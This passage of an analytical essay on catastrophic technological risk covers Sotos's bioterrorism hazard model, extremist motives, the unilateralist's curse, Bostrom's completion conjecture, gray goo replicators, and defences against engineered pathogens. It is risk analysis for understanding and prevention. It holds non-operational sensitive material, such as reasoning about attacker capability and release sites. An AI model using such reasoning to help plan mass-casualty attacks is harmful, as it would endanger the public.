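| Pathogen research, upper figure | 0.00008% | 1 in 225 billion | 870,000 years |

Part of the gap arises because Sotos describes the collapse of civilization, which is easier to cause than extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also warn that their historical methods leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that gives many more people access to advanced biological weapons. Even so, we can't forecast when civilization will end from a quantity whose plausible values differ by a factor of 100,000.

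### How well do the assumptions hold?

Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is a poor test of whether someone could end civilization. Sotos says that only biologists who know how to do it should count, but uses authorship because no better measure is available. Most of the 180,000 people counted probably could not do it, but the count also leaves out skilled people who publish little, including those in secret state programmes.

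Holm (2017), in *The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”*, complains that writers imagine a garage biohacker who can design, produce, weaponize and release a pathogen without falling ill or attracting attention. He calls these abilities "to some extent mythical" because they don't reflect what laboratory work is like.

Sotos also considers that money may be the real obstacle. If an attack cost a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families could have afforded it in 2021, and at the same P the median wait would be 251 years. If one of them had a 15 percent chance of attacking each year, the wait would drop to 4.2 years.

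When actors are not equally dangerous, as in that example, the chance of a safe year is the product of 1 − Pᵢ over all the actors, where Pᵢ is the chance that actor i causes a catastrophe that year. When the individual chances are small, this product is close to exp(−ΣPᵢ), so the risk depends on their total. Someone three times as dangerous as each of the others adds as much to that total as three of them.

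For a given total risk, the chance of survival is slightly lower when some actors are more dangerous than others. Two actors with a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe leave an 81 percent chance of a safe year, while one with 20 percent and one with zero leave 80 percent. The difference almost disappears when the risks are small. If 18 of the 180,000 had a 1 percent chance each and the others had none, the chance of a safe year would be 83.45 percent, compared with 83.53 percent if the risk were spread evenly. The distribution would matter much more to the police, who could remove all the danger by stopping those 18 people but would achieve almost nothing by stopping any 18 if the risk were spread evenly.

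Uncertainty about P has a much larger effect if the same unknown P applies to everyone. Suppose P is equally likely to be one in a million or one in ten billion. If it is one in a million, 180,000 actors would almost certainly end civilization within a century. If it is one in ten billion, civilization has a 99.8 percent chance of surviving the century. The overall chance of survival is therefore about 50 percent. Putting the average P into the formula gives about 0.01 percent, which is too low by a factor of several thousand.

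The answer of 0.01 percent would be right if a separate coin toss decided whether each actor was dangerous, because about 90,000 of them would then be dangerous. If one toss decided for all of them, there would be an even chance that none was dangerous. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) makes the same point about aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy has many civilizations or none, the average number would be meaningless, and an empty sky would only mean that the result was none.

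Much of the uncertainty about P is probably shared. Sotos argues that nobody can rule out a genetic sequence for a microbe deadly enough to end civilization. If one exists, he thinks people are safe only because it is hidden among an enormous number of harmless sequences. But if none exists, no biologist can find one, however many try. That possibility is also a problem for Cooper's explanation of the empty sky, which works only if such a pathogen is possible for practically every intelligent species.

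Despite this uncertainty, lasting survival is impossible at either value of P, because neither is zero. Even with P at one in ten billion and 180,000 actors, the median wait for a catastrophe is about 38,500 years.

Assuming independence can overstate or understate the danger. If an attack takes a team of five, five experts make up only one capable actor. If attempts come in bursts of ten but their average number stays the same, there are only a tenth as many bursts, so the median wait is up to ten times as long. But Bostrom suggests that a first attack with an easily made weapon would give many people the idea, which could shorten the wait for the next.

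P is the chance that an actor succeeds, not the share of biologists who are murderous, so one in a million is a less cautious estimate than it may sound. If one biologist in a million tried each year and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the median wait would be 385 years instead of 3.8. An attacker would need a disease that reached remote populations, overcame rare genetic resistance and escaped detection and treatment. Sotos doubts that defences would keep up, but keeping P constant also means assuming that they never improve.

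The argument that bioterrorism will cause a catastrophe also assumes that nobody learns from smaller attacks. Holm thinks an attack that killed a million people would lead governments to impose much stricter regulation and surveillance, making another less likely. The argument therefore holds only if terrorists become capable of causing a catastrophe before any large but survivable attack takes place. He considers this "possible, but not very likely".

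The pattern in past terrorist attacks supports him. If it continued, there would be about seventy attacks that killed more than a million people for every one that killed more than five billion, so a smaller attack would very probably come first and serve as a warning. But the pattern may not continue, because past attackers mostly used weapons that could not spread by themselves, and someone who wanted to kill everyone would have no reason to carry out a smaller attack first.

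People also have to notice the warning. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax to try to cause mass casualties. The attack failed so completely that the police learned of it only after the cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Does certainty require more and more actors?

Any constant EP above zero makes catastrophe certain, as in the earlier case of two nuclear powers that never acquire a third rival. Growth in the number of actors only brings it forward. If the median wait would be M years with a constant number of actors, and the number instead grows at a steady rate g while P stays fixed, the wait becomes

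ln(1 + gM)/g.

If the number of capable people grows by 1 percent a year, a wait of 600 years shrinks to about 195. A wait of 500,000 years, like the one implied by past terrorist attacks, shrinks to about 850, but by then the number of capable people would have grown from 180,000 to about 900 million. That growth can't continue indefinitely, although capable AI systems might add to the number of actors. Once every potential actor is capable, the risk can rise further only if P rises.

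Lasting survival is possible if P falls fast enough to keep the sum of EP over all future years finite. Suppose the yearly risk starts at a level that would give a median wait of 600 years if it stayed constant. If the number of actors, E, grows by 1 percent a year while P falls by 2 percent, the yearly risk falls by about 1 percent a year, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is 89 percent.

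Lasting survival can be impossible even if P falls faster than E grows. If E grows in proportion to the number of years n, and P falls in proportion to 1/n², the yearly risk falls in proportion to 1/n, which is too slow. If P falls in proportion to 1/n³ instead, lasting survival becomes possible.

We therefore can't tell from the number of capable people alone whether P will fall enough to offset growth in that number. P depends on what people want, how hard the attack is, and how likely others are to stop it.

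### Who would want to end civilization?

Bostrom's argument that an apocalyptic residual exists is close to an appeal to the law of large numbers. Among billions of people, some will be willing to cause mass destruction because of ideology, revenge, extortion or delusion, or to see what happens. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do it and could not be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

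The law of large numbers helps much less when only a small group has the necessary skill. If one expert in a million belonged to the residual, the expected number among 180,000 experts would be 0.18, and there would be an 84 percent chance of there being none. Bostrom's figure is a share of the population, whereas Sotos's P is an annual probability for each expert. If careers lasted thirty years, about 6,000 new experts would join each year, including one member of the residual about every 170 years. "One in a million" therefore implies a much smaller risk as a share of the population than as an annual probability, unless extremists are more likely than other people to train as biologists.

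Some groups have wanted to kill on this scale. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction. The group R.I.S.E. wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity with biological weapons, and the Gaia Liberation Front argued that only human extinction could save the planet. Bostrom adds that Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. None of these groups had the ability to cause a global catastrophe.

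States came much closer to having the skill. For most of the twentieth century, at least one government had an offensive biological weapons programme, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of no evidence that any of them directly tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence. Skill and intent have mostly belonged to different people, and this may have done more to keep P low than any shortage of either. That separation could weaken if the work became easy enough for a group like Aum Shinrikyo to do.

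Most biological attacks on record were small. The risk assessment that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use lists 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014. Only the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed anyone, causing five deaths. The assessment also lists 24 crimes with biological agents from 1990 to 2015, which caused one death in total.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a November 2018 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether small groups were becoming more destructive at all. He had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking, though people often claim there is one. The post quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. It also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal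 weapons are in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats the trend as established, but damage records would be slow to show a trend. A single attack can do more damage than all the others combined, so decades of data may show no trend even if the danger is growing. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, account for most terrorism deaths in the United States. Damage also differs from E, which counts what people could do, whether or not they have done it.

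Sotos offers data on the tools instead. Papers with "in silico" in the title, a term for biology done by computer simulation, went from none before 1993 to a total of 11,392 by June 2021. He concedes that publication counts don't predict how capable the software will be. They also don't show that more people can end civilization, so answering Hanson's challenge still requires measuring what small groups can do.

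Changing people's motives might reduce the danger, but Bostrom expects little from it. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent. In Sotos's model, halving P halves the hazard rate. The estimates differ because Bostrom asks whether a new technology would devastate civilization at all, when nobody knows if that would take one attacker, ten or thousands. He treats each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of willing people then prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one, which is a narrow range. In Sotos's model, one attacker is enough and attackers appear at random, so halving the rate at which they appear doubles the average wait.

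Ćirković compares the residual to the richest 1 percent, because the membership of both keeps changing. He argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies drive people into the residual, and he calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is a young astrophysicist who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to catch potential destroyers and thereby create more of them.

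A character in a novel can show that the process is imaginable but not how common it is, and he doesn't estimate the size of the effect. It would have to be large for surveillance to backfire. If surveillance stopped nine in ten attempts, it would raise the risk only if it made more than ten times as many people try. Still, his point undermines any forecast that holds P fixed for centuries, because P could rise or fall depending on how governments treat people.

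### When nobody means any harm

P would stay above zero even if nobody wanted to end civilization, because well-meaning people can make terrible decisions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and could each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each agent independently estimates the step's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, one overoptimistic agent is enough to cause the harm.

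If p is the chance that any one agent makes this mistake, the chance that at least one of N agents does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, the same formula as in Sotos's model. Suppose the agents' errors follow a bell curve and the true value of the step is one standard deviation below zero. Each agent then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly going ahead, and with four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent.

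The number of agents matters most for steps that are obviously bad. If the true value is five standard deviations below zero, the chance that one of four agents goes ahead is about one in a million. With 180,000 agents, it is 5 percent. That figure depends on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where real errors of judgement may behave differently. It also assumes that the agents err independently. Experts who read the same journals and talk to one another share many of their mistakes, so adding more of them raises the risk by less.

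One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

Agents who know about the curse can partly correct for it by asking what it would mean if only they thought the step was worthwhile. In one version of the model, the best rule for four agents is that each acts only if their own estimate of the value is more than one standard deviation above zero. If all four follow this rule, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step in the earlier example falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a general principle of conformity, which would make people in this position less willing to act alone.

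The same arithmetic applies when any one agent can block something good. A safety treaty that needs every country's signature is less likely to succeed as the number of countries grows, even if they all have good intentions. Conformity would help here too, because a lone objector would be less willing to use a veto.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the advice, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, since people who defied a cautious majority may often have been right. It is a weaker objection to a narrow rule for steps that could end civilization, because no surviving civilization could have a record of such a step ending it.

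## Will everything that can be built be built?

Premise 5 of the inevitability argument is that somebody will build whatever people can build. Bostrom (2009) makes a similar but more careful claim in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" as long as research and development "do not effectively cease".

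The argument is mostly that building things gets cheaper over time. Even if nobody funds a line of research because it looks useless or dangerous, scientists elsewhere keep improving their instruments and understanding, until the neglected technology takes very little effort to develop. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. If the cost of an equally demanding project fell by 5 percent a year, it would take 193 years to reach $1 million, which a small group could afford. But costs don't have to keep falling. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are still hard to make more than eighty years after the first bomb.

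Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might never develop some technology even though research in general continues, which is what anyone who wants to hold back a dangerous technology hopes for.

Even if the conjecture is true, it is weaker than premise 5. It concerns capabilities, and very different devices can often provide the same capability. Bostrom also says that having a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. According to *Knowledge of Bomb Can Be Acquired in Five Years*, an August 1945 newspaper report, the physicist James Chadwick said that any nation with reasonable industry and the right materials could develop an atomic bomb within five years. The Soviet Union took four years, but 81 years after the report only nine states have nuclear weapons.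 Sweden started a programme and gave it up, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

### Chance, search and competition

A technology can arrive because somebody discovers it by accident, because somebody sets out to find it, or because rivals each fear the other will get it first.

Chance discovery works only for things that are simple or common. Suppose a dangerous molecule is a chain of 100 links, and each link can be any of 20 units, which allows about 10¹³⁰ different chains. Testing a trillion random chains a second since the universe began would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁹ of them. A chemist who understood the molecule well enough to get each link right separately would need at most 2,000 trials. Nielsen concludes from the similar case of ice-nine that, in general, dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding that directs a search, and seldom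 from luck.

He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they had learned enough chemistry, anyone who could make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that burned across the planet. They would learn that chemistry because it is useful, even if nobody was looking for a weapon.

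People need a motive to search deliberately, and curiosity can be enough. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he finds it very tempting to prove that some easy recipe for mass destruction exists, though he thinks scientists ought to resist that temptation. Warnings can also motivate people. To Nielsen, early warnings about the dangers of AI seem to have inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

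The atomic bomb is the standard example of a technology built because of competition. James Chadwick, who discovered the neutron in 1932, later recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable". He reasoned that other people would soon have the same ideas and that some country would act on them. Today in Science History's *Sir James Chadwick Quotes* reproduces the remark, which comes from an interview that the historian Charles Weiner recorded on 20 April 1969.

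In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of James Chadwick by Charles Weiner*, Chadwick described the particle accelerator he built at Liverpool in the 1930s. He wanted it for basic research, but its first real use was in the experiments that showed a bomb was feasible. This is a small example of the completion conjecture, since physicists had paid for the equipment before anyone wanted a weapon.

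The British MAUD Committee, of which Chadwick was a member, also concluded that nuclear weapons were possible and even inevitable, according to the Nuclear Museum. The historian Richard Rhodes agrees in the Nuclear Museum's *Richard Rhodes' Interview*, and traces the inevitability to the principles behind scientific research. But those principles can't explain why the bomb was built as early as 1945. Governments spent so much so quickly because they were at war and feared that Germany would build one first.

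Germany was not close to building a bomb. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, and the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist who left for moral reasons. Many of the others had justified their work by the German threat but carried on after Germany surrendered, which shows that a race can start from a mistaken belief about a rival and continue after the rival is gone.

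Fear of a rival also makes people accept risks they would otherwise avoid. Bostrom imagines a 1 percent chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and supposes that settling the question would have taken another ten years. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have wanted to wait, and without a rival they could have. But they might have gone ahead anyway, because they could not count on Hitler to hold back over a 1 percent risk.

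### Self-replicating nanomachines

Nanotechnology is a good test of premise 5 because people predicted both the technology and the catastrophe decades ago. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by placing molecules one at a time and could copy themselves, and he expected them to come. Foresight International's review of the book summarizes his reasoning that the benefits of technology and the pressure of competition push people forward, and that since nobody can slow the pace, people must improve their foresight instead.

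Drexler also warned that tough replicators able to eat almost anything might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the gray goo problem, and he thought a simple laboratory accident could cause it. Together, the two claims make an inevitability argument. If competition guarantees that replicators will exist, and one accident with them is fatal, then disaster requires only that the accident happen.

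Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, accepted the danger but not the claim that nobody can slow down. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics shared a new kind of risk, because their products might copy themselves and a small group could misuse the technologies without large facilities or rare materials. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, meaning limits on developing the most dangerous technologies and on pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and secretly expanded its own programme.

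The same year, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out how fast replicators could consume the living world. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, he estimates that the simplest suitable replicator would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least about 100 seconds to copy itself. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, and 23 percent of that is carbon. Starting from a single replicator, about 109 doublings would turn all that carbon into replicators, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

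Physical limits make the process much slower than that. Replicators that spread from one place on a wind of 10 metres per second need about 23 days to reach the other side of the Earth. Replicators built to the designs of the time might also have to wait for scarce elements, and a shortage of sulfur could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumes that replicators would give off about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed, so consuming the whole biosphere would release about 5 × 10²³ joules. An Earth 4°C warmer than today's would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more into space, and at that rate would take about 20 months to shed the heat. If replicators consumed the biosphere in three days, as Drexler's warning suggests they might, the Earth's surface would reach around 250°C by the same physics. Freitas concludes that slow replicators would leave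 time for a defence, and that the authorities would find fast ones sooner because of their heat.

That is reassuring only if somebody is monitoring the right places. Ten doublings before the end, the replicators would have consumed only a thousandth of the biosphere. Even at a pace that would eventually warm the planet by 4°C, they would have warmed it only a few thousandths of a degree at that point. Monitors would have to find local hot spots, because the average temperature would rise noticeably only very late. Freitas makes vigilant monitoring a condition of his conclusion.

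For premise 5, his account of how such machines could arise matters more than their speed. He thinks they could emerge only from a long, focused effort or from deliberate experiments in creating artificial life, and that they are highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. A machine that can digest every kind of living thing, find its own energy and copy itself outdoors has to meet many complex specifications at once.

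Drexler came to a similar view. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, which the Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004) presented as a scientific answer to an overactive fear. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Drexler now accepted that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. A factory could fix its tiny machines in place, supply them with a special raw material and send them instructions from outside. A machine that came loose would have neither the material nor the instructions. Phoenix was more worried that such factories could make powerful weapons in huge numbers, without the weapons having to copy themselves, and that this might set off an arms race.

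Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, let alone a replicator that could live on leaves. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope. They have made DNA structures that copy themselves, but only from parts that researchers supply. The delay is evidence against predictions that replicators would arrive soon. It is weaker evidence that they will never be built, because much of the delay may be due to technical difficulties that further research could overcome.

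The case for expecting gray goo has weakened, even though runaway replicators are as physically possible as they were in 1986. Somebody must still have a reason to build a device that is possible. An accident would require somebody to build something close to a free-living replicator for another purpose. Once manufacturers can get everything they want from machines fixed in place, they have no commercial reason to do that, and the chance of an accident may be very close to zero.

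Safe factory designs do little to prevent a deliberate attack, because an attacker would want exactly the features that a manufacturer leaves out. Advanced factories might make the attacker's work much easier. An attack could also be faster than an accident. With 10,000 release sites spread evenly over the Earth, the time that replicators need to spread on the wind falls from 23 days to under six hours, though the limit from waste heat still applies. Anyone who says that gray goo is inevitable therefore has to say whether they mean an accident or an attack. The hazard rate for an attack depends on whether anyone with the necessary skills would ever want to destroy the biosphere.

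### Technologies that people have held back

If everything that can be built is built, there should be no long-lived exceptions. Human reproductive cloning looks like one. Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997, and many countries soon banned the cloning of people. In 2002 a company called Clonaid said it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered proof, and nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

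Almost 30 years without a cloned person is strong evidence only against a fairly high yearly chance of success. If the chance had been 10 percent a year, the probability of a record this long would be about 4 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be 55 percent. Cloning a person also may not have been practicable for most of that time. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and researchers did not announce that they had cloned monkeys from body cells in the same way until January 2018. The eight full years since then rule out only rates above about 31 percent a year. It is also hard to tell how much the bans have mattered, because few people want a child who is a genetic copy of somebody else.

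More people want to edit the genes of embryos in ways that children will inherit, because this might prevent some inherited diseases. At an international meeting in 2015, leading scientists said it would be irresponsible to try before the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

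A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, China made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and an international summit in 2023 called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being. Nobody has confirmed another such birth. But in 2025 the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, while scientific and industry groups were calling for a ten-year moratorium.

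He Jiankui's experiment is evidence on both sides. He ignored the warnings only six years after the first demonstration of CRISPR, the editing tool he used, but others did not rush to follow him. For genome editing, that is a fairly good result, because the harm was limited to three children and any descendants they may have. The same record would be a total failure for a device that could end civilization, because a ban would have to stop the first violator, whom nobody would be left to punish.

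The United States and the Soviet Union built the capability for peaceful nuclear explosions and then stopped using it. Between 1961 and 1988 they set off about 150 nuclear explosions for civil purposes, such as digging reservoirs, releasing natural gas and putting out fires at gas wells. Some of the gas released by the American explosions was too radioactive to sell. Both countries stopped because ordinary explosives and drilling were usually good enough and the public disliked the fallout. They still have the capability, as the completion conjecture would predict, but nobody has used it for a civil purpose since 1988.

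None of these technologies would have given a decisive advantage to whoever had it first, so those who gave them up lost little. Their example is weak evidence about what would happen with a technology that did offer such an advantage. The nuclear weapons programmes of the 1940s are better evidence, and the competitors in that case didn't hold back.

Decades of restraint can't refute the claim that a technology will eventually be built, because the claim sets no date. They can only put an upper limit on the yearly chance of a breach, as the years without nuclear war do for the chance of war. For restraint to last forever, that chance has to keep falling fast enough, and the completion conjecture gives a reason to fear that it will rise as the work becomes cheaper. The record does refute the cruder belief that people always build a thing as soon as they can. Some technologies go unbuilt for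 decades after they become possible, and the world may be better prepared by the time they are built.

### If everything arrives, does the order matter?

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis has the condition that "technological development continues", which Ćirković calls "intrinsically ambiguous". It might mean only that research goes on, in which case a world could meet the condition forever and still leave one dangerous technology alone. Or it might mean that research goes on in every direction with nobody steering it, but then the hypothesis doesn't apply to a world that steers its research. The phrase "effectively cease" in the completion conjecture is ambiguous in the same way, because it doesn't specify what happens if research stops in one field and flourishes everywhere else. Bostrom tries to resolve this with his argument about falling costs, but that argument assumes that somebody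 will make the last small effort.

Bostrom calls giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". It would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Ćirković replies that repairing cars in general also looks unpromising, since a car has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic can do it because he has a mental map of what the parts do and which tend to fail. Ćirković thinks his proposed map of technologies would help in the same way.

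He answers those who think such a map is impossible by listing experts who wrongly declared things impossible, including Orville Wright, who said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. But these mistakes also show how poorly experts foresee what technology will do, as does Chadwick's remark that neutrons would be useless. A good map would also show the most dangerous places to anyone who wanted to go there.

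The two are closer than the car analogy suggests, since Bostrom supports holding back particular technologies. One of his examples is laser isotope separation, a way to enrich uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear energy would be worth the risk. Others disagree, and in 2025 the American company Global Laser Enrichment completed a large demonstration of a laser method for making reactor fuel.

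Bostrom also favours what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He had already argued that this is worthwhile even if every possible technology is bound to be built eventually. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, and it is much better for a defence to come before the weapon it protects against.

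Suppose a weapon will arrive in 20 years and a complete defence in 30, and that the weapon carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year until the defence arrives. The total chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If people delay the weapon by eight years, the chance falls to 4 percent. If they instead bring the defence forward by ten years, it falls to zero. Both technologies arrive in every case, so premise 5 is true, but catastrophe is not certain in any of them.

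Changing the order is hard in practice. To show why, Bostrom adds elastic bands between some of the balls in his urn, so that pulling one out drags others along. DNA synthesis machines, for example, help people who make medicines as well as people who might make weapons. He also replaces the single hand with a crowd scrambling for gold, glory and citations. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little safety because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others, to give developers their own reason to prefer safer ones.

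Bostrom concedes that getting the order right doesn't solve the problem if defence can never catch up with attack. In the example, if no defence were ever developed and the risk stayed at 2 percent a year, delaying the weapon by eight years would only move the median date of the catastrophe from 54 years away to 62. He notes that many people would still want the delay, since they and those they love might no longer be alive by then.

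## Can defence against engineered pathogens keep up?

Defence can lag behind attack every time and still make lasting survival possible, provided that the lags become less dangerous fast enough for their risks to have a finite sum. When an attack becomes possible before anyone has a defence in use, a vulnerability window opens, and it closes once the defence is in place. The risk from one window is roughly

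(number of capable actors) × (yearly chance that each one causes the catastrophe) × (years the window stays open).

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers 10,000 capable actors who each have a one-in-ten-million chance a year of ending civilization. Together they create a risk of 0.1 percent a year, or 1 percent over a ten-year period of vulnerability. Ending that period after one year would cut the total to 0.1 percent, the same reduction as removing nine tenths of the actors for all ten years. Sotos suggests that planners compare how long the cumulative risk takes to reach 1 percent with how long they need to develop a defence.

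Suppose a new window opens every decade. If each one adds a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, catastrophe is eventually certain, as in the earlier case of a dangerous new technology every decade. But if the first adds 1 percent and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the risks over all time add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 percent, even though new attacks keep arriving for ever.

Halving the risk with every window would be difficult. If people did this only by responding faster, they would have to shorten a ten-year window to less than four days after ten halvings. If no response ever took less than 100 days, each window would carry a risk of at least 0.027 percent and catastrophe would again be certain eventually, though the median wait would be about 25,000 years. Windows might also become more frequent. If their number doubled every decade while the risk from each one halved, the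 total risk would stay at 1 percent per decade forever.

A partial defence always leaves some risk. If a defence stopped 95 percent of the attacks in Sotos's example, the remaining risk would be 0.005 percent a year, with a median wait of about 14,000 years before an attack succeeded. Lasting survival would then require people to keep improving old defences as well as inventing new ones.

### Sotos's reasons for doubt

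Sotos calls it a truism that defence generally lags behind attack. One of his reasons is that attacks can come in series. If living things have a million different weaknesses and each takes a year to protect, a civilization is exposed for a million years. To have even odds of surviving that long, it would have to keep its average risk below one in 1.4 million a year. This is a strong argument against relying on defences that each stop a single attack, but some defences stop many. By the count Sotos cites, influenza A has about 12 trillion variants that differ from it at three points in its genome, and an air filter traps droplets carrying any of them.

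He also points out that people must deploy a defence as well as invent it. Unless they can vaccinate everyone beforehand, they must detect the attack, identify the agent, develop and test a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and distribute them before the disease takes hold. COVID-19 supports his point. Moderna settled on its vaccine design two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The first authorization of a fully tested vaccine came in December, after about 1.5 million reported deaths, and much of the world waited far longer for doses.

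Some defences may be impossible in principle. Sotos notes that Cooper, whose explanation for the empty sky relied on bioterrorism, applied to medicine a theorem that no program can correctly identify every possible computer virus. If a perfect detector existed, somebody could write a program that ran the detector on itself and spread only if the detector classified it as harmless. Every detector therefore misclassifies some program, but concluding that all detectors misclassify the same program would be the quantifier shift again. The theorem also concerns telling harmful programs from harmless ones, which a filter doesn't need to do. Sotos's own example is an attack that exploits the way all living things adjust their genes' activity to their surroundings, so that a cure would have to switch off something essential to life. Even then, people could survive by not catching the disease.

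An attacker could also target the people who decide when to use a defence. The alternative is to let everyone hold the remedy and decide for themselves, but Sotos thinks this would take more trust than any government has yet shown. Equipment that runs all the time, such as a ventilation system that cleans the air every day, partly avoids the problem because nobody has to order its use in an emergency. However, somebody has to keep paying for it through years without an attack.

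Finally, a disease could end civilization without killing most people if it stopped enough workers from running power stations and supplying food. That makes more kinds of attack dangerous, but it also means governments could start affordably by protecting those workers.

### Defences that don't depend on the pathogen

A general defence can stop an epidemic without being perfect. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, the outbreak shrinks once people block more than two thirds of transmission. Two independent measures that each block half would be enough, because together they block three quarters. Such a defence helps less against an attacker who can infect many people directly.

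The American workplace safety regulator estimates that a well-fitted N95 respirator cuts what the wearer inhales to a tenth. Trials have found much smaller benefits, partly because their results depend on how people use masks. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) promoted free masks in a random half of 600 villages in Bangladesh, which had about 340,000 adults in total. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by about 9 percent. Loeb and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 1,009 health workers to surgical masks or N95s. COVID-19 infected 10.5 percent of the surgical mask group and 9.3 percent of the N95 group, a difference too small to rule out chance. Neither trial tested what would happen if people feared for their lives and had reusable respirators at home. Supply is also a problem, since the American national stockpile held about 12 million N95s in March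 2020, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

**Clean indoor air.** Escombe and colleagues (2009) piped air from a tuberculosis ward in Lima to guinea pigs on the roof. Of the animals that breathed untreated air, 35 percent became infected, compared with 9.5 percent of those that breathed air only from days when ultraviolet lamps near the ward's ceiling were on. Far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that barely penetrates skin, could treat the whole room while people are in it. In a room-sized test chamber, it cut airborne bacteria by up to 98 percent (Eadie and colleagues, 2022). Evidence from everyday settings is weaker. A randomized trial of germicidal lamps in four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no significant fall in respiratory infections in its main comparison, though the lamps covered only shared areas and residents could still catch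 infections elsewhere. The engineering society ASHRAE issued a standard for controlling infectious aerosols in 2023, but it is voluntary.

**Early detection.** If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak three weeks sooner means finding it at less than a hundredth of the size. An American programme that tests volunteers arriving at airports reported one Omicron subvariant 7 days before anyone else in the country and another 43 days before anyone else in North America. But the programme was testing for a known virus. To catch an unknown one, laboratories have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample. The nonprofit SecureBio does this with sewage, but only in some American cities.

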